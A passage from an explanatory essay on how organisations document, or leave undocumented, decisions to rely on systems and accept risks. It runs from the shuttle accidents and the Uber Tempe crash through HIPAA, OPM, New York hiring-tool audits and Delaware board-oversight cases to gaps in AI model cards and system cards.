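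For Columbia, the evidence of thoughtless approval is stronger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that the shuttle's safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had tools for a better assessment. The Board also found that NASA did not fully understand why the tank shed foam on almost all flights, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. Accepting a risk without analysis is only a sign-off. An agency can deliberately accept a risk of unknown size, but an honest record of that decision would state that the size was unknown and explain why flying was worth it anyway.

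The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whom the Board scheduled to speak at one of its hearings, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way organisations get used to such defects. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, discuss it, and accept it for the next flight, perhaps with good arguments. The flight returns safely, so the next reviewers have a precedent as well as an argument, and rely less on the argument. After enough flights, reviewers treat the damage as normal for the vehicle.

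Precedents of this kind are much weaker evidence than they seem. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that the first 24 would all return safely. So 24 safe returns could not show that the risk was tolerable. The eroded seals that came back with some of those flights were evidence against the design, even though the flights counted as successes.

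The same reliance can therefore change from a deliberate decision to an unexamined default without any change in the paperwork. Reviewers may have decided to accept a defect the first time, but only repeated that decision by the twentieth. An investigator can check whether the reasoning changed when the evidence did. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Board's view that, in both accidents, managers might have reversed their definitions of risk if not for "many missing signals", including an absence of trend analysis. Reviewers who saw one flight's damage at a time had little reason to reopen the question. Similarly, nobody monitored the trend in fuel leaks across the Nimrod fleet. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave listed twelve parallels between Nimrod and Columbia, including "success-engendered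 optimism".

The decision about the shuttle as a whole came with a condition. The Board wrote that when NASA built an ["amazing, if compromised"] vehicle, it accepted a bargain to operate and maintain it in the safest possible way. Over time, people at NASA came to treat the shuttle as operational, though the Board thought it was still developmental. Anyone who had forgotten the condition could point to the original decision as if it still covered every flight.

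### Uber in Tempe: braking choices and the person behind the wheel

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The main source on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

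Several choices limited the car's ability to brake. Volvo had fitted the model with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that both were inactive. Uber's software switched them off whenever it was driving. Uber had also disabled its own system's emergency braking while the car was under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by the public broadcaster KQED. Another feature, "action suppression", delayed any planned braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

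These were real decisions with sensible motives, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag endangers whoever is behind it. But each decision left more for the operator to do. The preliminary report states that the "vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action" and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. In IEEE Spectrum's account, however, the car did alert the operator as it handed back control. That would have given the operator about a second to look up, understand and brake. Without an alert, the operator had to be watching the road already. Dashcam footage appeared to show the operator looking back and forth between the road and something inside the car. The operator began to brake after the impact.

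Uber told the NTSB that it relied on the operator, so the arrangement was intentional. But the explanation quoted in the preliminary report gives a reason for disabling the brakes and none for believing that a person would catch what the car missed. To decide that, someone would have had to ask how well people watch the road after hours in a car that mostly drives itself. The braking choices were decided and recorded, but they rested on a reliance on the operator that looks like an unexamined default. Crane's decision about web domains similarly rested on a power to delete that he had not considered. An assessment of operators' attention made before the crash would count against this reading.

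The NTSB also reported that all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. The other accidents were broadly similar. The Ariane unit shut down because its specification required it to, and according to the Review, both the Nimrod's hot duct and the valve that released the fuel worked as designed. A search for malfunctions would have missed all these problems, because they came from what people relied on, whether by choice or without thinking about it.

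### Does hindsight make drift look like choice?

A sceptic could say that investigators find decisions because they already know where to look. Once everyone knows which variable overflowed, a list of three unprotected variables that includes it looks like a gamble, but at the time it was one item among a great many. The Ariane Board says that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod fire "an accident waiting to happen", a judgement that is easier to make after the fire. On this view, the people involved took small steps under ordinary pressures, and investigators later described those steps together as a choice.

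The objection is good, and it applies in both directions, because testimony after an accident can make a deliberate choice look like drift, or the reverse. Evidence from before the accident is safer because nobody who produced it knew the outcome. Sorting the evidence by date shows which placements in the grid are secure.

| What people relied on | Place in the grid | Evidence from before the accident | Evidence from afterwards |
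|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane: three unprotected variables | Decided, with no reason in the code | Protection for four similar variables | Explanation of the workload limit and safety margins |
| Ariane: a harmless alignment routine in flight | Undecided and unrecorded | A requirement written for earlier rockets | The Board's guess about commonality |
| Nimrod: the hot duct | Undecided but recorded as decided | "Open" and "Unclassified", then "Tolerable" | Interviews, and comparison with the aircraft |
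| Challenger: seals in cold weather | Decided and recorded | Engineers' concerns on the eve of launch | The inquiry's reconstruction |
| Columbia: a tank that shed foam | Undecided but recorded as decided | Acceptances without supporting analysis | The Board's judgement of NASA's culture |
| Uber: restricted braking | Decided and recorded | The design of the software | Uber's reasons, as given to the NTSB |
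| Uber: the operator as backup | Probably undecided and unrecorded | A design that left emergencies to the operator | Uber's statement that it relied on the operator |

The classifications of the alignment routine and the Uber operator are the least secure, because both rest largely on finding no sign of an assessment, and the search could have missed one. The classification of the Ariane variables is more secure than it looks. The engineers gave their explanation after the accident, but the code already protected four of the variables before it. That fits a deliberate choice about which variables to protect much better than a team that had never thought about such errors.

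The Nimrod papers of 1998, written eight years before the fire, are the clearest answer to the sceptic. On 24 July that year an airworthiness review team reported low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. It called for "highly attentive management" to keep the fleet safe. Notes of a meeting on 24 September dismissed the warnings as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". A brief the following month regretted that some of the report reflected "crewroom gossip/whinges". No one could have written these papers to fit the accident. They show that officials received a warning, considered it and rejected it, so at least part of what later looked like drift involved a decision.

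They show less about the fire. The 1998 report was about people and money across the whole fleet, so rejecting it was not a decision to accept fuel next to a hot duct. Haddon-Cave writes that the warnings "proved to be very prescient", but that is a judgment in hindsight and does not settle whether the dismissal was reasonable. If the report really did lack evidence, it would have been fair to ask for more, but calling it gossip was a way to avoid asking.

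Dated evidence is most useful when it includes the option that people rejected. The 1992 change to the Ariane tests clearly meets this standard, because the project had planned to include the real units and gave its reasons for dropping that plan. Hazard H73 was marked only "Tolerable", so we can't tell whether anyone considered changing the duct or stopping the flights.

Investigators also see a skewed sample, because boards of inquiry don't examine reliance that works out. Two of Ariane's three unprotected variables caused no trouble on the flight. The engineers had left them unprotected in the same decision as the third, for the same kinds of reason, and had not explained the choice in the code for any of them. Without the explosion, an outsider would have had no particular reason to ask about any of the three.

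## When do auditors and courts treat silence as a decision?

Regulators, auditors and courts need a rule for what to presume when there is no record of a decision, because they can seldom reconstruct what people were thinking. Boards of inquiry can spend years on each of a few disasters, but regulators, auditors and courts deal with far more organisations, often before anything has gone wrong. In the United States, the rules for health data, federal computer systems, hiring software in New York City and company directors differ mostly in who should lose when nobody can tell whether anyone made a decision.

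### Unencrypted devices at a children's hospital

The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient information. It labels some safeguards "required" and others "addressable". According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), an organisation can adopt an addressable safeguard, adopt another measure with the same purpose, or do neither. It must document its choice in every case.

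Under 45 CFR 164.306(d)(3), an organisation must adopt an "addressable" safeguard if doing so is "reasonable and appropriate". Otherwise it must document why not, and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable. Encryption of stored patient data is addressable, so a hospital can lawfully leave a laptop unencrypted if someone has considered the matter and put good reasons on file. Without reasons on file, the hospital is in breach whether or not anyone thought about it.

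The HHS Office for Civil Rights, in its *Notice of Final Determination* (2017), imposed a $3,217,000 penalty on Children's Medical Center of Dallas. Consultants had told the hospital by early 2007 to encrypt its laptops. A second firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found encryption "necessary and appropriate" in August 2008 and recommended starting that autumn. The hospital had meanwhile begun giving nurses unencrypted BlackBerry phones, and let staff use unencrypted laptops until at least April 2013. Thieves took two laptops and a BlackBerry in 2008 and 2009. Then someone lost a BlackBerry with data on about 3,800 people at the Dallas/Fort Worth airport, and a medical resident lost an iPod with data on 22. A laptop with data on 2,462 people also disappeared from an operating room storage area.

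The office found that the hospital had failed to document "its decision not to implement encryption". That wording assumes there was a decision, but the evidence in the notice shows only that the hospital knew of the risk. The office dates this "actual knowledge" to March 2007 at the latest, but names nobody who weighed the consultants' advice and rejected it. An executive may have said no, since six years is a long time to overlook two reports and a string of losses. The project could just as easily have slipped from one budget to the next without anyone ruling on it. The office didn't have to find out which happened, because the hospital broke the rule either way.

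It charged the minimum of $1,000 a day for the 923 days from 30 September 2010 to 9 April 2013. That $923,000 covers both the missing encryption and the missing explanation, so the amount charged for the missing explanation alone can't be determined. The rest of the penalty was for poor control of devices ($772,000) and the disclosures of patient data ($1,522,000).

A written decision not to encrypt might have increased the hospital's penalty. The office classed the violations as having "reasonable cause", a tier that excludes wilful neglect. HIPAA's regulations define wilful neglect to include conscious, intentional failure to comply. The minimum penalty for neglect that an organisation does not correct was $50,000 per violation, up to $1.5 million a year for each requirement. At that annual cap, the encryption charge would have reached $6 million over the same four calendar years. If an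 executive had written "the consultants are right, but this is too expensive", the statement would have documented the decision clearly, but it could also have been evidence of wilful neglect.

No judge examined any of this, because the hospital did not ask for a hearing within the 90 days allowed. A court might have been less strict about the encryption itself. In January 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a penalty of about $4.3 million against another Texas institution, the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, over a stolen laptop and two lost USB drives. The judges held that the rule requires a mechanism for encryption, and that the centre had one even though staff had not used it on those devices. M.D. Anderson's policies told staff to encrypt, so unlike the Dallas hospital, it had made the decision but carried it out badly.

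### A proposal to take the choice away

HHS has since concluded that many organisations never make the decision the rule requires. In *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS writes that, based on its enforcement experience, "addressable" is "misunderstood to be optional". Organisations then skip safeguards that would have been reasonable for them. HHS adds that poor documentation leaves organisations unsure which measures they have in place.

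In 2022, an advisory committee suggested requiring organisations to adopt either an addressable safeguard or a documented alternative, which would have removed the option of doing neither. HHS went further and proposed to abolish the distinction between required and addressable safeguards, with limited exceptions. The department says organisations would then no longer have to analyse whether encryption is reasonable.

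When people keep skipping a decision, a regulator can demand better records of it or make the decision for them. HHS chose to make the decision on encryption. An inspector can see that a laptop is unencrypted without having to find out who decided that or why. The department concedes that this reduces flexibility, but for encryption the loss is probably small, since most software now includes it and the right answer is nearly always yes. The approach would work much less well where the right answer varies between organisations, as it does for most decisions about whether to rely on a particular AI system.

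The existing HIPAA security rule still applies, so hospitals must continue to document why they decline an addressable safeguard. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposal to overhaul the rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The department had planned to finish by May 2026, but in July 2026 it moved the date to July 2027 and changed the status from "final rule stage" to "long-term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, explains that an agency uses this category when it expects no action within 12 months.

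### Lapsed authorisations at the Office of Personnel Management

Federal agencies work under a rule that looks stricter. An agency may not run an information system until a senior official signs an *authorisation to operate*. The official reviews an assessment of the system's security and makes a *residual risk acceptance*, a formal statement that the risk left after safeguards is tolerable. In the early 2010s, government policy called for a new authorisation at least every three years. On paper, then, a missing or expired signature counts as a refusal.

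In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the federal government's personnel records and ran background checks for security clearances. Its inspector general reported in *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014*, published that November, that 21 systems had been due for authorisation during the year and that 11 were running without valid authorisation. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself. The auditors blamed inadequate planning by the offices that owned the systems and noted that those offices faced no consequences. They recommended that the director consider shutting down every system without a valid authorisation.

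OPM kept the systems running. In June 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records. That theft was eventually found to have affected about 4.2 million people, and a related theft of background-check records affected 21.5 million. Valid authorisations might not have kept the intruders out, since an official can authorise a badly defended system.

If the director's account is right, the inspector general's recommendation changed reliance on the systems from an unexamined default to an adopted one, even though the systems and their expired authorisations stayed the same. While authorisations were merely lapsing, nobody with authority seems to have considered whether the systems should keep running. In November 2014 the inspector general put that question to the director, Katherine Archuleta, and stated an alternative. She told a House committee in June 2015 that she had decided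 to leave the systems on because of everything that depended on them. She gave this account after the failure, but it is more believable than most because she was claiming a choice that by then looked terrible.

In April 2015, according to the inspector general's audit for the following year, OPM's chief information officer issued a memorandum extending every system authorisation that had already expired or was due to expire by September 2016. The stated reason was that OPM was moving to new infrastructure and would have to authorise everything again afterwards. The auditors warned that up to 23 systems could go without a thorough assessment of their security controls.

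That memorandum is good evidence that someone with authority considered whether to postpone the reviews and decided to wait, but it is no evidence of a decision about the risk of any one system. An authorisation is supposed to record a judgement about whether a particular system's remaining risk is tolerable, and nobody could make that judgement for up to 23 systems without the assessments. The memorandum also made the files less informative. "Expired" clearly marks a gap, much as the "Open" label did for the Nimrod's fatal hazard, while "extended" reads like an approval. A reader who saw only a list of systems with their authorisation dates would have thought matters had improved.

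### New York's missing bias audits

HHS and OPM's inspector general knew which organisations and systems their rules covered, but outsiders don't know which ones New York City's law on hiring software covers.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool in the city unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. An independent auditor has to repeat the audit every year, and the employer has to post the results. This looks like a "trusted if approved" rule.

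The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources. Two employers can use the same product, and the law may cover only one of them. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and has no duty to tell anyone what it decided.

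Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers obeyed the law. They trained 155 students to search employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work, such as warehouse jobs.

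The researchers could not say whether any of the 95% of employers with missing audits had broken the law. They call this condition *null compliance*. An investigator cannot tell whether the law applies to these employers, so a missing audit does not count as a violation. The term describes what the public knows, not a state halfway between obeying the law and breaking it.

The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may use no such tool, may be waiting for an auditor, may have sent its notice by email, or may have posted the material where nobody can find it. It may never have heard of the law, which would be an unexamined default. Or someone may have decided that the tool falls outside the law, or that publishing a finished audit would be too risky. A visitor to the website can't tell which reason applies, but a register with typed absences would give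 each one a different code.

Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Two sent audits that the students had missed, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Those 23 companies may have worked out their position only after receiving the letter, so their replies don't show that they had made a decision before then.

Some of the silence was deliberate. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing two groups below the "four-fifths" mark, a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a selection rate under 80% of the most-selected group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that mark. This is consistent with employers publishing only flattering results, though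 the researchers stress that it can't prove they did. Employers have a financial motive to withhold bad results, because a discrimination suit built on their own published figures could cost much more than a year of fines at the law's maximum of $1,500 a day, which comes to $547,500.

### A regulator that took silence for good news

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any.

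The comptroller's staff tested that inference by making complaints of their own. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The auditors knew which calls they had made, so they could check the complaint log against them, and most of the calls did not appear in the city's system as complaints about hiring tools. A log this incomplete could show few complaints at almost any level of compliance.

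DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none yet proved, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The choice of companies is a larger difficulty. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 because they had published audits, so even a flawless review would reveal nothing about employers that had not published audits.

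DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints are rare or to set up a process to find violations that nobody complains about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. The comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempts it. If the comptroller is right, null compliance is partly the regulator's choice.

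That choice may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget and staff, an early focus on algorithmic decision-making, and the power to issue subpoenas. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If the commissioner can use subpoenas under the hiring law, they could make an employer say whether it uses a tool and why it thinks the law does not apply, which 155 students could not do.

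### Directors and their minutes

Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, distinguish deciding from not deciding more explicitly than any of these regulators. Under the *business judgment rule*, they presume that directors who made a business decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. A shareholder who sues over the decision has to overcome that presumption.

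In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that the business judgment rule protects directors only when they act, and not when they have abdicated their functions or failed to act without having made a conscious decision. But the court added that "a conscious decision to refrain from acting" can itself be a valid exercise of business judgment. The remark was an aside, since the board had acted by approving an employment contract for a large shareholder, but courts have repeated it since. Directors who leave a risk alone therefore get the rule's presumption only if they considered the risk and chose to accept it.

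Losing the presumption does not make directors liable. In the 1996 *Caremark* ruling, the judge described liability for an "unconsidered failure of the board to act" as possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. Under later cases, shareholders must show bad faith, which they can do by showing that directors made no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. For two decades judges dismissed most of these claims at the outset, because carelessness alone does not amount to bad faith.

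*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a gap in the minutes could be enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce after a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people. A shareholder used his legal right to inspect the company's records, and his complaint relied heavily on what was missing from them. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports in the years before the deaths, but the minutes did not show that the directors had heard about them.

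Blue Bell's defenders answered that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. A lower court accepted this, but the Supreme Court disagreed because a company can comply with food regulations without its directors paying any attention to food safety. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was too central to its business for directors to leave it entirely to managers. The court inferred from the minutes that the board had made no effort to monitor food safety, and allowed the case to continue.

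Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after crashes of its 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. The shareholders had obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of company records. The court inferred from them that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that the full board had not discussed it regularly, and that the audit committee's work on risk had not covered it. When the board discussed the MAX, it had mostly discussed production and sales. A director had also publicly described the board's attention to safety after the first crash, and the court took the mismatch between those statements and the records as a sign that directors knew what they should have done.

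The absence of safety from the Boeing board's records is telling because the records are otherwise detailed. A board that keeps detailed notes on delivery schedules and none on safety most likely didn't discuss safety, whereas the same gap would mean little if the board kept hardly any notes. Similarly, a blank field in an AI register is stronger evidence when the fields around it are filled in.

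Both rulings came before any trial, when a judge draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour and directors have had no chance to testify that they discussed safety informally. Both cases then settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so no court has found as a fact that either board failed to consider the risk. An auditor who adopts the Delaware method should likewise treat an empty set of minutes as a reason to demand an explanation before reaching a conclusion.

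### Who has to explain the gap

| Regime | What is missing | What officials or judges presume | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health privacy | A reason for declining an addressable safeguard | A breach, whether or not anyone decided | The organisation must produce its reasons |
| Federal systems | A current signed authorisation | The system has no permission to run | The agency must show a signature, but the system usually keeps running |
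| New York hiring tools | A published bias audit | Nothing | Whoever alleges a violation must show that the law covers the tool |
| Delaware directors | Any mention of a central risk in the minutes | At first, that the board did not discuss it | The shareholder must prove bad faith, but the gap can be enough to avoid dismissal |

None of these presumptions turns silence into a decision. The Office for Civil Rights came closest when it referred to the Dallas hospital's "decision", but it also had two consultants' reports as evidence. Everywhere else, a gap in the record counts as a missing decision or a breach of the duty to keep records, or it has no significance.

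As with Reiter's airline database, a gap in the record proves something only if the reader knows that the rule applies and that any decision would have left an entry. Both conditions hold for a hospital's unencrypted laptop and roughly hold for a board that keeps minutes of every meeting. The first condition fails in New York because nobody outside the company knows whether the law covers the tool, and having more students search more carefully would not fix that.

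It makes sense to put the burden on the silent party, because the organisation is the only one that can easily supply the missing fact. A hospital can write a paragraph about encryption in an hour, while an investigator who arrives six years later may never learn what anyone was thinking. The presumption can be unfair to people who thought hard about a risk but forgot to write it down, because it treats them like people who never considered it. It can also teach organisations to produce entries for their own sake. Audit standards have separate requirements for what a reviewer's sign-off must show.

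Whether people keep records depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, and also on how a record could be used for or against them. In Delaware, the business judgment rule protects directors who minute a decision to accept a risk, so they have a good reason to minute it. Under HIPAA, a sound written reason is a defence, but an unsound one may be an admission. In New York, an employer that publishes a bad audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one that publishes nothing risks a modest fine from an agency that has rarely looked for violations. Employers there are therefore unlikely to be forthcoming.

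With a small change, New York City could learn why an employer has posted no audit. It could require every employer above a certain size to file one line each year, stating that it uses no automated hiring tool, that it uses one but considers it outside the law and why, or that it has posted an audit. An employer that had never heard of the law would file nothing, while one that had judged itself exempt would have to put its name to that judgement. Some employers would file carelessly or lie, but a regulator could check their statements against a vendor's customer list. Under the current system, an employer that posts nothing gives the regulator no statement to check.

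## What does a blank in a model card mean?

New York's employers have no form to fill in, so outsiders can't see which questions an employer skipped. Developers of AI models have had a standard form since *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a one- or two-page card accompany every released model. If a section of the card is missing, readers know which question went unanswered but usually can't tell why.

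### The 2018 template

The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main purpose was to make developers report results separately for different groups of people, because researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

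Mitchell and colleagues did not intend their list of model card sections to be complete, and they let writers adapt it to the model. They did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. In the template, they warned that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", for example because of a non-disclosure agreement, and asked for basic facts about the data instead.

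The template also asks writers to explain some of their gaps. If they can't determine what harm a model might do, they should say that they considered the harms but that these remain unknown. If they know that skin type matters but did not test for it, they should say why. One of the two sample cards, for a program that detects toxic comments, marks its training data "Proprietary" but still describes it as comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, labelled by paid or volunteer raters. So the first model cards already had wording for unknown harms, untested factors and proprietary data, but nothing obliged later writers to use it.

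Mitchell and colleagues assume that before a card goes out with a model, someone has carefully reviewed the model and found that its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks. But no section of the template covers who did this review or what they concluded, so a developer could complete every section without recording whether anyone made the decision to release the model.

### Four explanations for one blank

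Suppose a small developer's card has no results on child safety. At least four histories would produce the same gap.

| What happened | Did anyone decide anything? | What the card could have said |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought about child safety | No | Nothing, unless someone raised the question |
| Someone considered a test and did not run it | Yes, to release the model without the result | "Not tested, for lack of staff" |
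| Someone ran a test and kept the result back | Yes, to withhold the result | "Tested, result withheld" |
| Someone judged the test irrelevant | Yes, that the risk did not apply | "Not applicable: the model only identifies bird calls" |

Only the first history is an unexamined default, and it is the only one that a developer can't report unprompted, because writing "we never considered this" requires considering it. A fixed list of questions is therefore useful even if many of the answers are blank, because without the questions the gaps wouldn't be visible. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mostly from guidelines on AI ethics. Many of the guidelines called for developers to explain how they would keep a model accurate over time. The 2018 template has no prompt for this, and none of the ten cards provided it.

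### What the surveys counted

Researchers have counted the gaps in model cards several times, but their categories do not separate these four histories.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of filled and unfilled model card sections, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers all 74,970 models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 had a card. The researchers' software searched headings and text for keywords and recorded each section as filled or unfilled. It marked the training section as filled in 74.3% of the cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%.

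The share of cards with a limitations section was falling, which Liang and colleagues describe as an "increasing reluctance to address the limitations of models". Reluctance implies that developers thought about the limitations and chose not to discuss them, which can't be shown by recording only whether a section was filled in. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, and thousands of newcomers who had never thought about limitations would have produced the same fall. The researchers' statistical analysis adjusted for the type of model but not for who had uploaded it.

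A filled section can be just as misleading. Of the 639 cards that covered environmental impact, 542 had text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. The developers of those models may never have thought about emissions.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) assessed 100 Hugging Face model cards in December 2025, rating each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). These rates are far higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but the two studies' samples and methods differ too much to show that cards improved.

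The "mentioned only" rating marks sections that contain just a sentence or two of little substance, which a simple count would treat as filled. "Absent" still covers all four histories, and can also cover information that a reader failed to find. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers, rather than individual model cards, on 100 indicators, most of which measure whether the company discloses a particular fact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and changed the set of companies, so the fall doesn't only reflect changes in company behaviour. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models.

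A total out of 100 can't show why a company missed a point, but it helps to know that the researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 did, so someone at each of those seven had a chance to consider the questions. AI21 Labs, one of the seven, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The company evidently knew how to answer, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight, though it may not have measured the figures for its newer model. Asking can also fill in a blank, as in 2024, when several companies that were asked about the workers who create training data explained that they used none.

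What counts as a gap also depends on the questions asked. Wan and colleagues' index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues used language models to search public documents about 50 AI models, and placed xAI among the leaders, at about 80%. Their scoring gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, while the index includes many questions about data, computing power and a model's effects after release.

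A newer count covers cards that should be among the best. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, selected 48 long English cards for popular models and sorted their contents into a version of the 2018 template. Thirteen had nothing on ethical considerations, 19 had nothing on unsuitable uses, and 45 had no decision threshold, the score above which a classifier answers yes. Many of those 45 blanks are probably harmless, since models that generate text or images usually have no such threshold. The 13 blanks on ethics are harder to excuse, but every blank is labeled "Not available".

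*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single label can hide whether a model had a safety review. Dhar and colleagues compiled standard summaries of the published tests for three models and wrote "N.A" wherever they could find no public information. They found no specific safety evaluations for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found a blog post that mentioned a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee but gave no findings. The safety sections of both summaries contain only "N.A". Dhar and colleagues explain the difference in their discussion, but someone who read only the summaries would miss it.

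### Cards that state a determination

Leading developers' system cards are much longer but no more uniform, and a topic that one company covers at length may be missing from another's card. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five leading models of 2025. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 included an assessment of the model's welfare.

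Some of these cards include a conclusion about whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, which was not part of the 2018 template. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached the company's "High" threshold for cybersecurity. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway because it could not rule out the possibility. This is close to a decision record because it includes the question, the state of the evidence and the action that followed. A later reader can tell that the company considered the risk even though its tests did not settle it.

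Anthropic reached the opposite kind of conclusion in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026. It ruled out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could become such a replacement within three months, even with better supporting tools. Because the card describes this evidence instead of just stating "ruled out", a critic can object that the respondents were few and had an interest in the release.

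Neither card gives the amount of computing power used in training. Both companies must know roughly how much they used, and researchers ask about it every year, so the companies almost certainly chose to withhold the figure. But neither card marks it as withheld, so readers have to infer this from how the industry works.

### Two missing cards in April 2025

Sometimes a developer publishes no card at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. This explanation works like a typed absence for an entire document. It shows that someone at OpenAI had considered whether to publish a card, and it gave critics a stated reason they could dispute. It does not show which safety tests the company had run, since a developer can test a model thoroughly and still decide that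 it does not need its own card.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, on 25 March, also without a card. In early April, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when it became generally available. Google published a short model card in mid-April, so people had used the model for about three weeks without a published account of its safety tests.

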